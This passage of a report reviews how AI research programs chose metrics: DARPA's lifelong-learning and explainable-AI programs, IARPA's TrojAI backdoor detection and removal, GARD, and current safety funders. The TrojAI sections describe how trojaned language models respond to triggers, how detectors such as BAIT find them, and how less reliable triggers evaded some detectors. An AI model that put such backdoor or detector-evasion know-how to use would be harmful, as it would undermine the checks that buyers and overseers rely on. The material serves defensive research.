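| Backward transfer | Score on an old task after learning another ÷ score before | 1 |
| Relative performance | Total score during training ÷ a single-task expert's total over the same amount of training | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | (Peak score ÷ expert's peak) × (training the expert needed to reach its peak ÷ training the system needed) | 1 |

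A single-task expert is a system trained on only one task. A system that beat a metric's threshold counted as showing the part of lifelong learning which that metric measured. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (2022), the test team's specification, recommends rescaling all scores to a range of 1 to 101 before computing the metrics, so that no ratio divides by zero and readers can interpret maintenance as points gained or lost.

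Suppose the foundation's network learns cassava diseases and then maize diseases, with these test scores:

| Test | Cassava | Maize |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 20 |
| After learning cassava | 80 | 30 |
| After learning maize | 72 | 90 |

Learning cassava raised the network's maize score from 20 to 30 before it had trained on any maize, so forward transfer is 30/20, or 1.5. Learning maize then lowered its cassava score from 80 to 72, so maintenance is 72 − 80, or −8, and backward transfer is 72/80, or 0.9.

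For the other two metrics, suppose the network and a maize-only expert each train on 8,000 maize photographs. The network averages 75 during training and levels off at 90 after 4,000 photographs. The expert averages 60 and reaches 100 only at the end. The network's relative performance is 75/60, or 1.25, and its sample efficiency is (90/100) × (8,000/4,000), or 1.8. Both values are well above 1, so the network beats the expert on both metrics, even though its final score is ten points lower.

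### What each definition rewards

Forward transfer measures only how earlier training changes the first score on a new task. If cassava training had left the first maize score at 20 but let the network learn maize three times as fast, forward transfer would be 1, meaning no transfer. The metric also counts only the first time a system encounters each pair of tasks. Baker and colleagues chose this version because it gave one number for very different systems and because analyzing whole learning curves could take a lot of computing. Relative performance and sample efficiency can still reflect faster learning.

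Ratios also exaggerate gains from a low base. An 11-point gain on the rescaled scores gives a forward transfer of 12 when the score rises from 1 to 12, but only 1.22 when it rises from 50 to 61. HRL and Teledyne reported averages of 10 or more, which may partly reflect very low starting scores.

None of the five metrics measures how good a system is in absolute terms. A system that never learned anything would have a maintenance of 0 and a forward and backward transfer of 1, which is the threshold value for each. A system that scores 40 throughout training gets a relative performance of 2 if its expert scores 20, while one that matches an excellent expert gets 1. HRL trained its experts with the same architecture as its full system, so a weak architecture would also have produced weak experts.

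Some of the program's aims had no metric. DARPA's *L2M* lists safety limits as an aim, but none of the five metrics measures safety. The test team wanted systems to learn on limited resources but left computing requirements out of the five. By a rough separate measure, early versions took between 1.27 and 2.53 times as long to process each learning experience when they had several tasks to learn.

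### Pennsylvania's two classifiers

The University of Pennsylvania's team ran the same furniture-recognition tasks on two versions of its system. One version, DF-CNN, separates knowledge that all tasks share from knowledge specific to each task. The other, META-KFO, uses meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new data.

| Metric | DF-CNN | META-KFO |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −0.44 | −20.81 |
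| Forward transfer | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Backward transfer | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Relative performance | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| Sample efficiency | 1.61 | 3.40 |

DF-CNN forgot almost nothing, while META-KFO lost about 21 points on old tasks but was more than twice as sample-efficient. As in the re-scored translation tests, the winner depends on the metric. A robot that stays in one house and must keep recognizing the sofa needs DF-CNN, but one that moves to a new building every week might be better off with META-KFO.

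META-KFO's forward transfer was exactly 1.00 in every run because the system adapts only after it sees data from a new task, and forward transfer is measured before then. If the metric had been based on how fast a system learned the second task, META-KFO might have been ahead on transfer too.

### Trade-offs in the other systems

Teledyne tested its drone system with and without a component that consolidates memories. The component raised forward transfer from 10.47 to 11.69 but lowered maintenance from 1.68 to 0.56. Both versions exceeded the thresholds for these two metrics.

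HRL's driving system had a mechanism that protected old skills by making the weights behind them stiff. In lifetimes where each task came back several times in short blocks, HRL cut the stiffness to a tenth of its original value. Maintenance improved from −2.73 to 0.26, even though old skills had less protection, and relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07. According to HRL, the short blocks had left skills half-learned, and the mechanism had then protected those poor versions. Sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23. Over 15 pairs of lifetimes, only the changes in relative performance and sample efficiency were statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

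Argonne ran one learning algorithm in two environments, L2Explorer and its own simpler environment, Roundworld. Average maintenance was −4 in L2Explorer and 15 in Roundworld, and relative performance was 1.2 and 5, respectively. Researchers can calculate the metrics in any environment, but a system's score in one is a poor guide to how it will do in another.

SRI's results show most clearly why absolute skill matters. Sur, Faber and colleagues (2022), in *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent*, added a measure of their own, the reward a system earned on all its tasks at the end of its lifetime, as a share of what fully trained experts earned. Most versions of the system used replay, in which a system rehearses stored or imitated experiences from earlier tasks. These are the results when two StarCraft tasks alternated, with three turns each:

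| Version | Maintenance | Final reward, relative to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, no protection against forgetting | −8.99 | 0.90 |
| Replay with self-supervised image features | −8.05 | 0.87 |
| Replay alone | −6.13 | 0.82 |
| Replay, with rehearsal triggered by detected changes | −5.00 | 0.78 |
| Replay with compressed memories | −0.56 | 0.53 |

The two rankings are exactly opposite. Maintenance varied so much between lifetimes that the order of the middle rows may be due to chance, but the version with compressed memories was far behind on final reward, and it probably forgot little because it had learned little. When the system met six tasks once each, replay alone beat the ordinary learner on final reward, 0.80 to 0.64, so protection against forgetting helped there. The compressed version still came last, at 0.56, despite having the best maintenance score.

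Researchers usually describe the central problem of lifelong learning as a trade-off between stability (keeping what a system knows) and plasticity (learning new things). Baker and colleagues treat maintenance as a measure of stability and forward transfer as a measure of plasticity. Teledyne's experiment fits this description, but across the program's results the correlation between the two metrics was only 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Maintenance and sample efficiency had a weak negative correlation of −0.25, which Baker and colleagues take as support for a different trade-off, between learning quickly and learning robustly. Combining results from systems with different designs and environments can hide a trade-off that exists within each system, so the single-system experiments are better evidence for both trade-offs.

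### The metric that failed

The test team also tried to measure how quickly systems recover from a drop in performance. For this metric, called performance recovery, the team counted how much practice a system needed to regain its earlier score on a task, then fitted a line through these recovery times over the system's lifetime. A good lifelong learner should recover faster as it gains experience, so the line should slope downward.

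Some systems never regained their earlier score, so they had no recovery time to measure. Scores varied so much that the team often couldn't tell whether a system had recovered, and fitting a slope to noisy recovery times made the noise worse. The metric also needed many repetitions of each task. Baker and colleagues left it out of the final five, though the program's public software, described in PyPI's *Metrics for Lifelong Learning*, still calculates it.

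### Did the scores change what teams built?

Pennsylvania's robot for finding household objects went through three evaluations, labeled M12, M15 and M18:

| Round and method | Maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M12: intrinsic motivation | −60.1 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| M15: factorized learning | −14.0 | 1.95 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
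| M18: factorized, further tuned | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Intrinsic motivation gives a system internal rewards on top of the task's own. The team expected it to improve forward transfer, relative performance and sample efficiency, but all three scored below 1. The team then dropped the method and turned to factorized learning, which, like DF-CNN, separates shared knowledge from task-specific knowledge to limit forgetting. Members of the team had published factorized methods in 2019 and 2020, so the scores probably led them to choose among methods they already had. Intrinsic motivation also failed on four of the five metrics, so a funder using almost any one of them would have discouraged the method.

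The change between M15 and M18 is better evidence of steering. The team searched for new network designs and settings specifically to raise maintenance, which rose 18 points. Average sample efficiency fell by more than half, though the M15 figure varied too much between runs to give a reliable size for the drop. As with translation systems tuned to BLEU, the metric led the team to change a design within a method it had already chosen.

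Teams responded to the five metrics differently. Pennsylvania favored maintenance in both its classifier and its robot, while Teledyne's standard system kept the component that improved transfer but somewhat reduced maintenance. Baker and colleagues were not trying to find a best system, and they describe no contract that depended on the thresholds. Because the scores had no official weights, each team could decide which one to improve. This put less pressure on designs than a single score would have, but it also meant DARPA had no agreed way to judge whether Pennsylvania or Teledyne had made the better choice.

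HRL may have paired its system's components with metrics partly to present existing research to DARPA. Its slides in DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021) pair each desired ability with a metric and assign each of 11 components to an ability, as if HRL had built the system around the metrics. But HRL kept all five components assigned to recovering old skills, adapting safely, and scaling up to more tasks, even though the metrics for those abilities did not make the final list. A component's stated purpose could also change. In the slides, the modulated Hebbian network helps the system re-adapt to old tasks, while in the 2023 account it helps with new ones.

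DARPA's request for biological ideas, which was not a metric, seems to have affected methods more visibly than the scores did. Teledyne and HRL borrowed from the way brain chemicals regulate learning, Argonne from insect brains, and SRI from sleep. But DARPA may have picked teams that already worked this way.

These accounts come from the people who made the decisions. Members of the test team and all five performer teams wrote the main report together, and joint working groups had helped define the metrics. Both sides had reason to tell DARPA that the metrics were useful. Their involvement also makes it hard to know whether the metrics influenced the systems or just suited work already under way. The same problem arose with the speech tests that used a competitor's grammar.

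Still, the team reported several embarrassing results, including the failed recovery metric and Pennsylvania's rejected method. Only 3 of 18 system configurations met the maintenance threshold, compared with 13 for forward transfer. These admissions make the explanations of individual choices more believable, but the case studies are still not a fair sample because the teams chose which experiments to report. A component that a team kept despite bad scores might never appear. The report is also inconsistent about the number of thresholds met, giving both 45 of 85 and 52 of 90, while its published test statistics support 49 of 90 at the 5 percent level.

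### Use of the metrics since 2023

The metrics do not seem to have spread far. *Neural Networks* published the main report, by Baker and colleagues, in March 2023, and Stony Brook University's research catalog lists 23 Scopus citations for it. *L2Explorer* (2022) uses all five metrics, but the test team wrote it itself.

Other researchers had been using versions of "forward transfer" and "backward transfer" since at least 2017, so finding these terms in later research is not evidence of DARPA's influence. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) lists both among the field's most popular metrics, along with average accuracy and average forgetting.

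Two later papers used simpler or more specialized scores. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) compares robot-learning methods by their average success rate on a set of tasks called Continual World. *Trajectory Replay* (2026) evaluates image generators with FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, and a similar score. Two papers cannot represent the field, but they are consistent with the low citation count.

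The work required to use L2M's metrics may be part of the reason. They require a separate expert for every task and repeated tests on all tasks, and Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 lifetimes for each system. The program also had no common dataset or leaderboard, since each team worked in its own environment. L2M mainly offered a way to calculate scores, whereas MNIST spread because anyone could download the digits and compare their results with everyone else's.

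A final score can leave out earlier forgetting, as a result in *Trajectory Replay* shows. Ordinary retraining, with no protection against forgetting, raised the error on one set of images to about 97 after the first update. The error later fell to 36.0, nominally the best result on those images among methods that stored no old data. L2M's maintenance metric averages over every later test, so the earlier loss would have worsened the method's score.

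## Programs on explainable and secure AI

Three government programs tested qualities that matter for AI safety, none of which had a settled test when the programs began. DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded systems that could explain their decisions to their users. IARPA's TrojAI funded ways of finding hidden sabotage in trained models, and DARPA's GARD funded defenses against inputs designed to fool a model.

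### Explanations judged by their users

A computer can calculate all five lifelong learning metrics from a system's test scores. Explanations are harder to score because their value depends on who reads them. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) says that an automatic measure would be convenient, but that evaluators have to find out whether an explanation helps people. The intended users were intelligence analysts deciding which of the software's recommendations to pursue and operators deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

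Evaluation was part of the plan from the start. It appears in the outline of Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for possible applicants nine months before the research began. By 2019 the program had five kinds of measure:

| Measure | What evaluators wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Do users rate the explanation as clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Can users predict what the system will do, and do they know its strengths and weaknesses? |
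| Task performance | Do users make better decisions with the explanation? |
| Trust | Do users rely on the system when they should? |
| Correctability ("extra credit") | Can users find and correct the system's errors? |

An explainable system can easily score well on user satisfaction and badly on appropriate trust. For example, a farmer might like a phone app that circles the spots on a cassava leaf, but also believe it when its diagnosis is wrong.

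The planned experiments compared a system that gave full explanations with the same system giving partial explanations or none, and with a standard system built without explanation features. Making a model explainable can change how well it works, so without the standard system for comparison, a team could not separate any benefit to users from the explanations from any harm caused by a weaker model.

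In DARPA's explainable AI program, eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. DARPA planned to compare the systems on common problems in the second phase but dropped the plan. The program's managers and lead evaluator said in 2021 that exploring many approaches on many problems had seemed more valuable. The laboratory instead graded the design of each team's user study, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. A team could therefore earn a good grade for a sound study of an explanation that didn't help anyone. Grading study design put little pressure on teams to build any particular kind of explanation, but it also left DARPA without a way to rank the kinds they built.

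*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one of these studies, from the team led by Charles River Analytics. People played a small game built in StarCraft II in three stages: alone, with an AI helper, and with the helper after seeing explanations of its behavior. They could choose when to use the helper, so they had a reason to learn its weaknesses. The developers had to make the game hard enough for the helper to be useful, and the helper flawed enough for understanding it to matter. Comparisons between the stages also have to allow for players improving with practice.

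About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies. Some 10,800 of them worked unsupervised, for example through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Online workers are much cheaper to recruit than intelligence analysts but are only a proxy for them.

In their 2021 retrospective, the program's managers and lead evaluator reported that no kind of explanation suited every user. One team compared four combinations of two kinds of explanation, and none was clearly best. The psychology team was supposed to produce a computational model of explanation but produced only descriptive ones. Some teams found that training a system to give explanations improved its performance, although DARPA had assumed that the most accurate methods would be the hardest to explain.

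### Did the field keep the measures?

Researchers outside the program mostly did not adopt user studies. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate the method, and 128 of those, or 0.7 percent of the total, reported a human study. That figure probably overstates the neglect of user studies, because a search for particular terms can miss some studies and many papers that mention interpretability are not about helping users.

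*Position* (2026) reports a higher share, 11 percent, from a survey that left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In the same survey, 56 percent of papers claimed to test faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Researchers can often calculate faithfulness after every change to a system, while a user study is slower and costs more. Faithfulness tests, with their quicker feedback, spread much as hourly benchmark scores had in language research. DARPA seems to have influenced user studies mainly through money, since its own teams ran them and few others did.

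Researchers who study users of explainable AI measure much the same things as DARPA. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) sorts 97 papers by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or how well people and AI worked together. These measures are fairly obvious, so the resemblance is weak evidence of DARPA's influence. The review also found that the studies used hardly any insights from cognitive or social science, although DARPA had paid a team to supply them.

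Later work suggests that DARPA was right not to rely on satisfaction. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested a chess-teaching assistant and concluded that most explanations raise users' satisfaction whether or not they are correct. If a funder had judged teams on satisfaction alone, a team could have passed with fluent but incorrect explanations. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) noted that researchers rarely measured how well a person and an AI system made real decisions together. Researchers often asked people to predict the system's decision from its explanation instead. DARPA's measures of a user's mental model included such predictions. An analyst might predict a program's recommendations perfectly and still not know which ones to reject, so task performance was the better measure of what DARPA wanted.

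### TrojAI's choice to test finished models

A trojan is behavior that someone has hidden in a model. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A sabotaged cassava model might diagnose every leaf correctly, except that it calls the plant healthy whenever the photograph contains a certain colored sticker. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal this.

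IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 and began it in 2020. According to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI tested only finished models because many organizations get their models from other companies or public websites and never see the training data. A detector received a trained model and had to return the probability that it contained a trojan.

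Because of this choice, the program did little work on finding tampered examples in training data. It also left out trojans that alter a model's architecture, on the grounds that a buyer could compare the architecture with a published one.

The program required sabotaged models, so the test and evaluation team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, for tasks ranging from reading street signs to detecting malicious software. For each round, NIST released a training set and withheld the test set. Performers submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, at most about once every 12 hours, and NIST ran them on computers with no internet access. This slowed debugging, because research code often fails when someone other than its author runs it.

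A public leaderboard showed the results, and teams without contracts could enter. Reese and colleagues involved fewer outside researchers than they had hoped, though they say the public datasets became a standard in AI safety research.

### What the detection metrics rewarded

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a detector gave to the correct answer, averaged over all the models. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 50 percent scores 0.69.

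Suppose a detector examines ten models, assigns 99 percent confidence to each verdict, and is wrong about one. Its cross-entropy is 0.47, almost all of it from the single mistake. If its developers cap its confidence at 90 percent, the score improves to 0.33, although its verdicts are the same.

Performers soon learned to cap their probabilities in this way and spent a lot of time adjusting them. The penalties could be large. In the August 2020 round, a detector from Indiana University had some ability to tell the models apart, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times what it would have scored by answering 50 percent for every model.

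IARPA later made ROC-AUC the primary metric. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. If five of the ten models in the example have trojans, the detector scores 0.9 both before and after its developers cap its confidence.

The new metric saved teams effort but did not measure whether a detector's probabilities were accurate. A buyer with a single model to check needs accurate probabilities, because the buyer has nothing to rank the model against and must decide whether, say, 60 percent is high enough to reject it. In the April 2024 round on language models, detectors from Purdue University and SRI both had a perfect ROC-AUC, but their cross-entropies were 0.32 and 0.28, about what a detector would get by giving the right answer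 a probability of 75 percent every time. The first metric clearly changed how teams spent their time, but nothing suggests that either metric changed how their detectors looked for trojans.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Most detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis summarizes the suspect model's weights, for instance by their average and spread in each layer, and compares the summary with those of models known to be clean or trojaned. It does this without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for a small change to the input that reliably forces one particular output. If it finds such a change, the model probably has a trojan.

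Weight analysis is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it worked much less well on large models. Trigger inversion takes far more computing and was arguably the program's most successful approach. Performers' results varied a great deal from round to round:

| Round | One weight-analysis method (ROC-AUC) | Best reported trigger inversion (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
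| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Navigating a fixed maze, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Navigating a random maze, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

A funder would have favored weight analysis if it had held only the September 2022 round, but would have thought this version of it useless if it had held only the February 2023 round.

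The difficulty of detection also depended on how the test team made the models. When it trained each one from a random start, the models' weights differed widely, which made weight analysis harder. When it altered copies of one existing model, detectors could look for suspicious differences from the original. The team trained from scratch whenever it could, to make the problem harder and more realistic. But Reese and colleagues also worry about someone altering a popular public model and uploading the result under a similar name. For a buyer facing that threat, altered copies are a more realistic test, even though they are easier to analyze.

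Researchers published Neural Cleanse, a well-known version of trigger inversion, in 2019, before TrojAI began. The program therefore seems to have selected an existing method that worked and then funded several years of improvements to it. Weight analysis owed more to the program, because performers needed many labeled models to train their detectors and NIST supplied more than a thousand in some early rounds. In later rounds, NIST supplied far fewer, sometimes only one clean model and one trojaned one, to push teams toward methods that a buyer without such a collection could use.

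The test team found that combining detectors from different performers worked better than combining detectors from a single performer. A program that kept only the leader after each round would have lost that advantage.

### Overfitting to the test rounds

The test team checked whether detectors had learned to recognize trojans or only the models in a particular round. It looked separately for overfitting to the training models, overfitting to the hidden test set through repeated submissions, and specializing in one round.

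For the February 2021 round on image classification, the team ran detectors on the training set and two hidden sets, the test set and the holdout. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones. For example, three early entries from a group that included Purdue did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout, so performers had apparently not extracted the answers by submitting repeatedly, a risk described in the theory of test-set reuse.

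The hidden test sets did not prevent detectors from specializing in a single round. The test team ran detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds. An entry from Arm and the University of California, San Diego, did well on the December 2020 models it was built for, but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. SRI's February 2021 entry also did well only on its own round. The Purdue group's later detectors performed better across rounds, which the test team counted as a success. The differences between rounds were fairly mild, since all three used the same basic task.

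Adapting a technique to a new domain was much harder. One that worked on images often failed on text until its developers had done much more work. The test team also found that detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the suspect model. A buyer who doesn't know how a model was trained cannot adjust for these details.

Once a performer had beaten a round's pass mark, its next entries often scored worse, and the test team thought it was trying more experimental methods. If so, performers had room to take risks because the pass mark was fixed and exceeding it earned nothing extra. A contest that ranked them until the last day would have discouraged such risks.

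Real models may be harder to check for trojans than TrojAI's test models. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake this for a trojan. The test team tried to reduce such false alarms by making its models accurate and hard to fool, but false alarms remained a problem throughout the program. A buyer whose models were trained less carefully should expect more of them.

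### The verdict on language models

The results that Reese and colleagues report are more mixed than their conclusion that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible." In the April 2024 round, the best entries from four teams perfectly separated the trojaned language models from the clean ones.

However, that round had only 12 hidden models, and the trojans in them suited BAIT, Purdue's detector. Each trojaned model had learned to produce a fixed sentence when it saw its trigger. Such a model tends to finish the sentence when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tried each word in the model's vocabulary as a possible beginning and checked whether the model gave unusually high probability to the words that followed. It also scored perfectly on a revised version of the round at its first attempt, without tuning.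 But it would probably miss a trojan that made a model behave badly in general, because there would be no fixed sentence to complete.

The rules for building the round also helped the detectors, because the test team included only trojans whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the team ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable trojans, their scores fell by widely varying amounts, with the lowest about as good as guessing. A similar experiment on a 2023 question-answering round lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so less reliable trojans do not always evade detection.

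TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion weights, and the program barely tested triggers based on an idea or the course of a conversation. The pessimistic verdict may well be right for bigger models and subtler attacks, but the program's detection rounds did not establish that.

### From finding trojans to removing them

IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 and added mitigation, which means removing or disabling a trojan while keeping the model useful. Throwing away an expensive model because it might contain a trojan is often impractical. The first scored mitigation rounds came in 2024.

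The new metric, fidelity, multiplies two fractions:

fidelity = ((A₀ − A₁) / A₀) × (U₁ / U₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after treatment, and U₀ and U₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after. If treatment cuts the trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A treatment that left the trigger working 28 percent of the time but did not reduce accuracy would get the same score. A bank worried about sabotage might reasonably choose the first treatment, while a company that mainly wanted accurate results might choose the second.

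A clean model has no trigger to disable, so the scorer set the first fraction of its fidelity score to 1. In the language-model round, the leaderboard's averages imply that 9 of the 21 hidden models were clean, so a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored 9/21, or 0.43. By late December 2024 the best entry had scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 percent of the time after its treatment. Three of the seven listed entries scored below 0.43. Fidelity therefore made the progress on language models look much greater than it was.

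Results on images were better. SRI's method compared a model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 ordinary images, then corrected what looked wrong. SRI reported a fidelity above 0.9. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

The funded teams that had built detectors now built repair tools as well. This is a simple case of steering, though the teams could draw on older ideas, such as a method for pruning trojans out of neural networks that other researchers had published in 2018.

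### GARD and its shared testbed

DARPA started its GARD program (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) because existing defenses protected models only against specific attacks that their developers had defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). In a common example of an attack, small alterations to a stop sign made a model read it as a speed limit. DARPA also criticized the usual tests of robustness as simplistic and possibly irrelevant to security. A defense can look strong because its developers tested it only against a weak attack, much as handwriting programs in the 1960s looked accurate on their developers' own samples.

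DARPA therefore paid for better testing, among other things. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, it asked for evaluation frameworks as well as theory and algorithms. The program produced Armory, a testbed that runs repeatable tests of defenses in realistic scenarios, which DARPA (2021) released along with other tools. These included a library for testing models against several kinds of attack and a public dataset of real-world examples (ExecutiveGov, 2021). The program's manager said the aim was to teach researchers "how their ideas really work" and how to avoid common mistakes.

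GARD gave its own performers a common way to test defenses, but there is little evidence that it changed practice elsewhere. The notice on Two Six Labs' *GARD-Armory* reserves the original testbed for GARD performers and directs everyone else to a newer, more flexible library. The developers evidently expected outside users, but nobody seems to have counted how many defenses those users tested with Armory. Such a count would show whether Armory spread as MNIST did or stayed mostly within the program, like the lifelong learning metrics.

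### Choosing the threat and keeping the tests current

The TrojAI test team both made the trojans and scored the detectors. It knew every correct answer, so it could score objectively, but it generated the attacks by its own rules and did only limited work on attackers who adapt to the detector. In its XAI program, DARPA gave performers much more freedom. It described the intended users in general terms and let each team choose a task and recruit participants. The studies covered many situations, but DARPA could not easily compare their results. GARD's shared scenarios were a compromise, since every defense could be tested the same way without the program depending on one kind of attack.

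TrojAI's tests became outdated quickly. The program produced 27 sets of models between June 2020 and December 2024, about one every two months, but still fell behind new models. Researchers first got access to Meta's LLaMA language models in early 2023, and TrojAI's first round on such models came more than a year later. XAI's measures have stayed useful longer because they concern people. An evaluator can ask whether a user knows when to trust a chatbot just as easily as when to trust an image classifier, but has to run a new study each time.

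Work that the programs did not score often turned out to matter. XAI treated a user's ability to correct the system as extra credit. Its managers later highlighted a result from the University of California, Berkeley, in which letting users give a system advice increased their trust more than explanations alone. They called such systems key to people and AI working together more closely. TrojAI had no score for telling a human operator what a detector had found, which Reese and colleagues now list as a need. They also advise organizations to check where their data and models come from and to monitor models in use. TrojAI's detection scores gave no credit for this work because detectors were given only the finished model.

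## What safety funders ask for now, and how they should choose metrics

TrojAI gave the teams it funded a common hidden test and a pass mark. Most current funders of AI safety research pick projects by expert judgment, agree on milestones with each grantee, and mostly let researchers decide what to measure, without setting a common test or pass mark.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, leads the Alignment Project, a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the project's terms. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public body, funds software with mathematical proofs of security, most recently through the call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026). Two American philanthropies, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, have also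 issued large calls. Coefficient Giving published its $40 million call for technical research, *Request for Proposals* (2025), under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in 2023, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ran a prize contest called SafeBench in 2024 and 2025.

| Program | What applicants must do | Who judges | If a project falls short |
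|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK AISI) | Pass five criteria, then meet agreed milestones | Expert reviewers and a panel | A review may end the grant or seek a partial refund |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | Build secure software with machine-checked proofs | ARIA staff, using a separate team's attack reports | The team studies the report and sets a new target |
| 2025 safety call (Open Philanthropy) | Propose work, preferably in one of 21 areas | Staff | No penalty stated |
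| Trustworthy AI (Schmidt Sciences) | Defend the validity of any new test | Staff and outside reviewers | No penalty stated |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | Give rigorous evidence for any safety claim | Peer reviewers | No pass mark |
| SafeBench | Submit a new safety benchmark | A panel of judges | No prize |

### Judgment first, milestones afterwards

The Alignment Project's five criteria are relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an application has to pass all of them, but none is a test score. The project has no preference between theory and experiment, and accepts papers, code, simulations or prototypes as results. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications, of which 101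 were shortlisted and 60 won grants. By then, the coalition's funding had grown from £15 million to £27 million.

Control is tighter after the award. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, once a grantee has reported on its milestones, and compares the final report with the agreed outcomes. How much room this leaves for failure depends on how the milestones are worded. A team whose method does not work can still meet a milestone that requires running an experiment, but not one that requires a working method.

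The grants are also short. UK AISI recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for others. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's tolerant appointments took four or five years to show an advantage, so grants this short would probably end before a similar effect appeared.

### Proofs, attacks and a canceled competition

ARIA's program comes closest to a common test, although each team builds something different. A "blue team" spends six weeks building a component, such as the software that decides which devices may join a private network, and proving that it has certain security properties. A separate "red team" then has a week to break it. In the eighth week the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees with ARIA on its next target. ARIA considers the attack results alongside how precise the specification is, how realistic the assumed threats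 are and how likely anyone is to use the software. It gives no formula for combining them.

A proof is an unusually strict metric because it covers every input, whereas a test covers only a sample. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, argued that an AI system would find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than an ordinary test. But a proof covers only what is in the specification. If the specification assumes that approved devices are trustworthy, the proof does not cover an attacker who steals one. ARIA acknowledges this problem and hired, or plans to hire, the red team to look for such gaps.

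The program originally also had a machine learning track, which would have given £18 million to a single nonprofit. Applicants would have proposed technical milestones and agreed on them with ARIA staff. ARIA canceled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model had exceeded expectations, including on the evaluator METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete. The abilities ARIA had planned to pay for now seemed likely to arrive without its funding. Ammann writes in the program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the money went to proof tools instead.

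ARIA had in effect concluded that its £18 million would only speed up progress. Its decision also shows that a benchmark can influence a funder, since results from METR's benchmark, which ARIA had no part in setting, helped change what ARIA funded.

### Steering by topic

Open Philanthropy set no common score in its call, but it favored some topics. It starred eight of the 21 areas as favorites and warned of a high bar for three others: new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, conceptual work on AI risk, and more transparent model designs. Moonshots and conceptual work are especially hard to score, and they were at a disadvantage even without a required metric. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned toward areas the evaluators knew, and did not claim to have found the most important ones.

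Staff judgment had a large role. Applicants began with 300 words. After they sent in their plans and budget, a short video call could be enough to decide a small grant. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, trainees placed at the organization assess possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and interview outside experts. This approach is closer to Licklider's funding of people he trusted than to DARPA's contests, although it involves more paperwork and advice.

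Schmidt Sciences has the most demanding policy on benchmarks, and lists proposals for new tests "without a credible validity argument" among those unlikely to win funding. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) asks for evaluations that measure the intended property, predict behavior in real use, and stay informative when developers try to raise their scores. Applicants must also explain what the field would learn if the project failed. These are good questions, but reviewers have to judge the answers before the test exists, and nobody can know how well a test withstands optimization until someone has optimized against it.

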